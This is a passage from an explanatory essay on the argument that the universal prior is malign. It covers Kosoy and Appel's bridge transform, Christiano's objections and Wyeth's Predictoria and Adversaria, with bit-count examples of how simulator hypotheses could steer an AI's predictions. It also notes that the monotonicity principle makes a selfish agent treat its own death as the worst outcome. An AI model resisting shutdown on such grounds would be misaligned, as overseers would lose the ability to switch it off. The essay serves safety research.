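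The simulation hypothesis has an advantage because it explains why the observer is the Holy One, not because it explains Bayaria's laws especially well. Suppose the direct hypothesis needs 90 bits to pick out the Holy One from everything else in Bayaria and 60 bits to read its observations from its nervous system. If simulators imitate only about a thousand important observers, the simulation hypothesis needs 10 bits to pick out the Holy One and perhaps 20 to read data the simulators have written in a convenient place. That saves 120 bits, so the simulation hypothesis is simpler overall if the simulators' universe and motives take fewer than 120 bits to describe.

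One reader doubted that a mind like ours would reason this way. The reader argued that human motives attach to concrete things, and that no argument from metacosmology could persuade a normal person to stab their family. Kosoy asked the reader to imagine being highly confident that the simulators would send the whole family to heaven if the reader did it and to hell otherwise, and noted that we already let surgeons cut people open for their own good. The reader couldn't imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any such argument. Kosoy thought this was only because nobody knows any metacosmology yet, and that metacosmology would be more convincing if it explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain.

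The reader also asked whether Kosoy herself would come to believe the simulators' story if she studied the subject long enough and, if not, why an equally good reasoner would. Kosoy answered that the argument depends on who is considering it. The Holy One has good reason to think simulators would target it, while a milkmaid has very little. An AI and its user could therefore reason equally well and still reach different beliefs, like the oracle and the farmer in Matolcsi's story.

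She added that a Cartesian agent might learn to see itself as part of the physical world. One of its hypotheses could be a smaller reasoner that thinks this way and tries to predict the agent's data. She suggested that people may do physics like this, which could explain why science took so long to develop. But the smaller reasoner would have its own goals, so the agent might only replace one hostile hypothesis with another.

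### What a bridge rule adds

Kosoy's proposed remedy appeared in November 2021 in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, written with Appel. The paper begins with the bridge rule, its name for the pointer. In a Cartesian hypothesis, the bridge rule has to turn a physical state, such as a quantum wavefunction, into the pixel values of a camera, and the agent's commands into the movements of a robot. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. Hutter roughly estimated the opposite, with 160,000 bits for the known laws and 111 for finding one person, but he left out the instructions for reading the person's nervous system, which could be most of the total.

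A rule for reading data from a robot takes about as many bits as one for reading data from a random clump of dust in space. So a Cartesian agent starts out thinking it is as likely to be the dust as the robot.

The loss bound limits this problem, since a predictor learns a 1,000-bit bridge rule with only about 1,000 bits of total loss. But Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learners can need far more data than the bound suggests. A six-digit password takes only about 20 bits to write down, but someone guessing it may need a million attempts. The bound also offers little protection against a hostile hypothesis that predicts just as well. If the true bridge rule makes the direct hypothesis 500 bits longer than the hostile one, the hostile one has $2^{500}$ times its weight, or more than $10^{150}$.

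Cartesian hypotheses can also include strange exceptions to the laws of physics using very few bits. "Every pixel is black" is a short description of a camera's data, but describing the same event in terms of particles would take an enormous number of bits. A hypothesis in which physics changes as soon as every pixel goes black might be only 15 bits longer than the direct hypothesis, which would give it about 1/33,000 as much weight. But throwing a towel over the camera would also turn every pixel black, and that shouldn't make anyone doubt physics.

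Kosoy and Appel also object that a Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted. We favor the theory of evolution partly because it explains how we came to exist. A Cartesian agent sees no need for such an explanation, so it misses a good reason to expect to find itself on an inhabited planet rather than in a dust cloud.

### A theory that does without the pointer

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis describes a universe without specifying an observer. It is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs, including outputs the agent doesn't know. Kosoy and Appel determine which programs the universe is running by applying the same mathematical operation, the bridge transform, to every hypothesis. The agent knows its own source code, so it can locate itself by finding the inputs on which the universe runs that code. The transform is part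 of the agent's method of reasoning, so its length doesn't count against any hypothesis.

For example, suppose a program prints either 0 or 1, and a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the program prints 1 and 0.2 if it prints 0.

| | Lit | Unlit |
|---|---|---|
| Program prints 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Program prints 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The smaller values add up to 0.3, which is the part of the lamp's behavior that is the same whatever the program prints. The probability that the universe isn't running the program can be at most 0.3. If the lamp lit up exactly when the program printed 1, anyone could read the output from the lamp, so the universe would have to be running the program. If the lamp behaved the same way in both cases, the universe might not be running it at all.

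The theory requires beliefs that are less definite than ordinary probabilities. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. Kosoy explained that with ordinary probabilities, the transform would imply that more or less every program is always running. For example, the answer to whether the universe is running "2 + 2" would always be yes. The question becomes meaningful only if the agent is deeply uncertain about a program's output.

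Kosoy and Appel define the agent's goals in terms of computations too. Otherwise each hypothesis would have to specify how its particles make up the things the agent values, such as diamonds. That translation would be another bridge rule, and simulators could shorten it by representing diamonds in whatever part of their universe is easiest to read.

Without bridge rules in the hypotheses, Mu, the simulating superintelligence from Kosoy's earlier example, can't gain weight by making its data easier to read.

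The theory has a strange consequence, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. The bridge transform can establish that a universe is running a program but never that it isn't, because a closer look might reveal the program running in finer detail. The agent therefore can't rank a world lower for running more computations. A selfish agent must regard death as the worst possible outcome. It must also accept extra copies of itself, even miserable ones, because only the best-off copy counts.

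People can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing, so the principle doesn't seem to fit human preferences. Kosoy and Appel suggest that people may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may contain a mistake, or that we should accept the consequence. About a year later Kosoy had found no new problems with the theory, but she still considered this the strongest objection and had no comfortable answer. The principle is a serious drawback in a design for an AI that people may need to switch off.

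### Christiano's 30 bits

Kosoy thought her theory would remove the "astronomical advantage" in length that hostile hypotheses have, though she didn't claim it would eliminate them. She thought a learner could then deal with the rest by asking for help whenever its leading hypotheses disagree. Christiano agreed that removing bridge rules takes away one of the simulators' advantages. But they would still gain from the anthropic update, because they concentrate on situations where they can have influence.

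He pointed out that asking for help stops working once hostile hypotheses have more than 99.9999999 per cent of the weight. The true hypothesis then has less than one part in a billion, or about $2^{-30}$, so for asking to work, its description can be at most about 30 bits longer than theirs. He didn't think a better treatment of the pointer would be enough to ensure this.

Even a 30-bit gap may be too large, since by Kosoy's own count it could lead such a learner to make about a billion requests.

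Kosoy asked why removing the pointer wouldn't be enough. Only the laws of physics would be left to describe, and she saw nothing about those laws that a hostile hypothesis would explain better than the true one. This is a good argument if the simulators' universe is about as complex as ours, but theirs could be much simpler. In the earlier invented example, the laws and initial conditions took 750 bits for an outer universe and 1,100 for ours, so deleting both pointers makes the simulation hypothesis 350 bits shorter than its rival. In one version of that example, the simulation hypothesis had been the longer one because it needed a long pointer to the simulated data. Removing pointers can therefore help simulators as well as hurt them.

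However, a large weight might not give the simulators much power over Kosoy's agent, because the agent judges policies by their consequences in every universe it considers. Christiano thought any agent that did this would be fine. He wrote that hostile hypotheses might dominate predictions of his own experiences, but not predictions of the things he considers morally valuable. His reason was the agent's decision theory, not its treatment of the pointer. Kosoy replied that her theory is a precise version of updateless decision theory with some additions, so their positions were closer than they first appeared.

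Kosoy thinks it can be reasonable to believe in simulators. Suppose metacosmology showed that simulators prefer universes with a particular value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, and we measured that value in our universe. An AI would then have evidence that our universe is simulated, and its user could examine the same evidence.

Kosoy also suspects that agents in the same universe who follow her theory would eventually agree, so an AI and its user would reach the same beliefs. The Holy One could then no longer believe in simulators whom the milkmaid had no reason to believe in. But Kosoy said she had no proof and couldn't yet state the theorem exactly. The result would also require the user to follow the theory, which would be hard for a person.

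### Predictoria and Adversaria

Cole Wyeth, who studies AIXI at the University of Waterloo, initially rejected Christiano's argument. He thought that if the universal prior gave simulators a lot of weight, we should too, so it made no sense to call this an attack. He also complained that people made claims about the prior without proving theorems. In April 2025, after talking with Kosoy and others at a conference, he published *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, in which he accepted that the argument had no obvious logical flaw but still doubted its conclusion.

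Wyeth uses the name Predictoria for the universe where someone uses the universal prior. Adversaria is another universe, simple and computable, whose inhabitants want to influence decisions in Predictoria. They simulate Predictoria from the point of view of important decision-makers and interfere just after a major decision. The pointer for the simulation hypothesis has to specify the right simulation inside Adversaria.

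Wei Dai had already responded to Wyeth's earlier objections by writing out the two descriptions. He assumed that both universes are deterministic and have the same laws, $P$, but different initial conditions. The real Predictoria takes

$$K(P) + K(\mathrm{IC}_P \mid P) + K(\mathrm{Ptr}_P \mid \dots)$$

bits, and a simulation of it takes

$$K(P) + K(\mathrm{IC}_A \mid P) + K(\mathrm{Ptr}_{\mathrm{Sim}} \mid \dots).$$

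Here $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when given $y$, and the dots stand for everything already described. $\mathrm{IC}_P$ and $\mathrm{IC}_A$ are the initial conditions of Predictoria and Adversaria, and the last terms are the pointers. The terms for the laws cancel, and Adversaria's civilization and computers need no separate description because they develop from the initial conditions. Dai therefore expected the two totals to be about equal.

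With invented numbers, a small difference between the pointers decides the outcome.

| | Real Predictoria | Simulation, longer pointer | Simulation, shorter pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Initial conditions | 100 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Pointer | 150 bits | 170 bits | 130 bits |
| Total | 1,250 bits | 1,270 bits | 1,230 bits |
| Weight relative to the real Predictoria | 1 | about one millionth | about a million |

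With the shorter pointer, the description of the simulation is 20 bits shorter than that of the real Predictoria, so the odds are $2^{20}$ to one, or about a million to one, in favor of the simulation. If the pointer is 40 bits longer, the odds are about a million to one against it. No published estimate of the pointer's length is accurate to within 40 bits.

Dai also imagined that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, each with about the same weight as the real Predictoria. That would add another 40 bits to their combined lead. But if a program has to find the simulations by serial number, as in the earlier example of copies, the whole advantage disappears.

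His argument also requires civilizations like Adversaria's to have a total weight not much lower than that of civilizations like Predictoria's. If only one civilization in a thousand goes on to run hostile simulations, the simulators lose 10 bits. Dai thought the number of simulations would more than make up for this, but that again depends on how their pointers work.

One commenter suggested that Adversaria could lie in Predictoria's own future. Our descendants might keep records of the data we gave to a predictor and copy them to a place that a short program can read. The laws and initial conditions would be the same in both descriptions, so only the pointers and the descendants' motives could make a difference. Because the data already exist, this version doesn't need a second universe or a computationally demanding simulation. But the descendants would have to care about influencing a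 decision made long before their time.

### Why easily described moments become rare

Some versions of the simulation hypothesis predict constant interference, which we don't observe. Dai thought this absence wouldn't necessarily count against simulators, because after interfering they could stop that simulation and use the computer to run a new one from an undisturbed copy of Predictoria. He concluded that the simulations' combined weight need not fall over time.

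Under the universal prior, the simulators can't keep the predictor expecting interference forever if none occurs. Every new simulation needs a share of a fixed total weight, and it loses that share when the interference it predicts doesn't happen. If the simulators start with a million times the weight of the direct hypothesis, the loss bound allows the predictor at most about 20 bits of further excess loss. Giving a 10 per cent probability to interference that doesn't happen adds 0.15 bits of loss, so the predictor can do this only about 130 times.

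Wyeth reached a similar conclusion by counting descriptions. A complete simulation hypothesis also has to specify the moment of interference. He expected simulators to choose pivotal moments, which have short descriptions. Fewer than $2^{20}$ programs, or about a million, are shorter than 20 bits, so at most about one second in 900 of a 30-year record can have a description that short. In a 3,000-year record, the limit is about one in 90,000. As time passes without interference, people in Predictoria should learn that they are not in the kind of simulation where interference happens.

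Wyeth considered this point clear but admitted that it doesn't defeat Christiano's argument. Description lengths grow very slowly with time, so fear of Adversaria could influence people for many years, especially around important decisions. A simulator who waits for one pivotal decision also needs only one short description, even though such decisions are rare.

### The demands on Adversaria

Wyeth initially thought that Adversaria's pointer gave it no advantage, because its inhabitants also had to specify which planet in Predictoria to imitate. He changed his mind because of the anthropic update. The inhabitants care only about decision-makers, so most of the planet's description takes no extra bits. The dispute is then about whether this saves more bits than it takes to describe Adversaria's physics.

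He also had a reason to think the difference can't be very large. Since intelligent life fills Adversaria, a program that computes Adversaria needs few extra bits to define intelligence. The direct hypothesis could reuse that definition to find an intelligent observer in Predictoria. If this takes 15 bits, Adversaria's lead from ignoring lifeless places is at most 15 bits, or about 33,000 to one, which is still enough to control an important prediction. The lead would be larger if the simulators imitate only the few intelligent observers whose decisions matter, because a definition of intelligence doesn't pick those out.

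Wyeth then listed what Adversaria needs:

- Its description must be short.
- Intelligent life must evolve there, without the program having to define intelligence.
- The evolution must happen fairly quickly, because a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits.
- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing universes they can't physically reach, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
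- They need a lot of computing power.
- They may have to coordinate with simulators in other universes, even though no computable universe contains a device for calculating the universal prior.

Predictoria should be computable and preferably simple, or Adversaria will have to run far more simulations to include it. People in Predictoria must also be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately.

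Each of these demands can be met, but together they can remove a large lead. Suppose one in ten short universes meets each of the other five demands on Adversaria, and the demands are independent. Then only one in 100,000 meets all five, which removes about 17 bits and reduces a million-to-one lead to about ten to one. The fractions are invented and the demands are unlikely to be independent, but the example shows why several moderately unlikely conditions matter when the lead is uncertain.

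Wyeth compares the argument to a case for believing in God, which he summarizes as "I think, therefore God exists." On that reasoning, it is surprising to be a conscious being rather than a rock, so perhaps a conscious creator made the universe and takes a personal interest in beings like Himself. We should then work out what He wants, in case He overturns the natural order to punish us. Wyeth had assumed that Occam's razor defeats both arguments, but he now thinks the universal prior gives the simulator argument more weight than we would, because a reasoner using that prior would be surprised to find itself running inside a robot.

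The theory of evolution would reduce that surprise, since it explains why there are minds on this planet without appealing to a creator's wishes. But as Kosoy and Appel point out, a Cartesian agent can't count this explanation in the theory's favor.

Wyeth guessed that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and he wasn't sure that the question matters for AI safety. No machine could compute the exact prior, and the argument may not apply to an approximation. One commenter on his post prefers to consider a version that limits the length and running time of programs. Another replied that the time limit would usually exclude our universe, because simulating it takes so much computation. The remaining programs would then not consist of laws, initial conditions and a pointer, so the diagnosis about pointers wouldn't apply to them. They might still include efficient learners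 with goals of their own.

### Agents that predict themselves

Several later works try to make universal induction treat the reasoner as part of its world. Each changes some part of the problem, but none settles how many bits the pointer takes.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct change to AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts its observations and treats its actions as a free input. The changed version, joint AIXI, uses the universal prior to predict actions and observations together, as a single sequence. This can fail even in a very simple world where every observation repeats the agent's last action. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct observations shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows.

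Such sequences can't come from a computable source, because then the loss bound would apply. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one itself. They also show that rescaling the probabilities for the next symbol to add up to 1, a standard adjustment, lets the predictor learn any deterministic environment whatever the actions are. It is an open question whether this works for environments that involve chance.

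Adding actions to the sequence doesn't remove the pointer, because a program that prints one agent's record still has to find that record in some universe. Simulators would have to reproduce the agent's actions as well as its observations, but simulating the whole agent produces its actions anyway.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles, because its hypotheses can include worlds containing agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for groups of agents. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions and observations. The prior still favors short descriptions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents can make consistent predictions about one another, even when each is predicting the others' predictions.

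They also prove that, under this prior, an agent's behavior always carries some information about its environment, because similar agents have a shorter joint description. Suppose an agent's program takes 500 bits. If a universe contains this agent and a particular unrelated one of the same length, describing the two takes 1,000 bits. If it contains two copies of the agent, describing them takes 500 bits plus perhaps 10 to say that the program occurs twice. The agent therefore has good reason to expect others like itself, including in a game where cooperating makes sense only if the other player reasons the same way.

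This partly corrects the universal prior's failure to treat the predictor as part of the universe. But the saving doesn't clearly favor the direct hypothesis, because a description of a universe where someone runs copies of the agent can also reuse the agent's program. The prior would help against simulators only if it made an agent in its original surroundings easier to describe than a copy on someone's computer.

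*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a post from November 2025, divides the pointer into two parts. The first picks out a region of space and time. The second, the phenomenal bridge, is a general rule that maps what happens in any region to the experiences there. The post examines an argument that the universal prior disfavors computationalism, the view that experience depends only on what a brain or computer computes. A rule based on a physical field could derive experiences directly from the physics, while one based on computation may have to decode several layers of hardware and software, as Leuenberger argued for simulated brains.

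The post's author finds the conclusion hard to accept and suspects that a short general rule determines which computations a physical object carries out. There is no agreed version of this rule, and it might be uncomputable, in which case no program could contain it. The bridge transform is one attempt at such a rule. The rule's length matters for simulation because a robot's camera data also lie beneath several layers of hardware and software. If reading the data takes many bits, simulators have an advantage because they can write the same data directly into a simple physical feature. A short general rule would reduce that advantage, but the hypothesis would still need to specify which region to read.

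*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines an embedded agent as an algorithm that its environment simulates, and uses the environment itself as the reference machine. This choice could give the direct hypothesis a large advantage. If our universe is the machine, its laws need no description, while Adversaria's laws, if they are different, have to be written as a program that runs in our universe. If our laws would otherwise take 1,000 bits to describe, the direct hypothesis becomes 1,000 bits shorter. If the two universes have the same laws, as Dai assumed, both hypotheses become shorter by the same amount, so the direct hypothesis gains no advantage. But a reasoner who doesn't know whether it lives in Predictoria or in a simulation in Adversaria doesn't know which universe to use as the machine. Choosing the machine this way assumes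 an answer to the question that the prior was supposed to help with.
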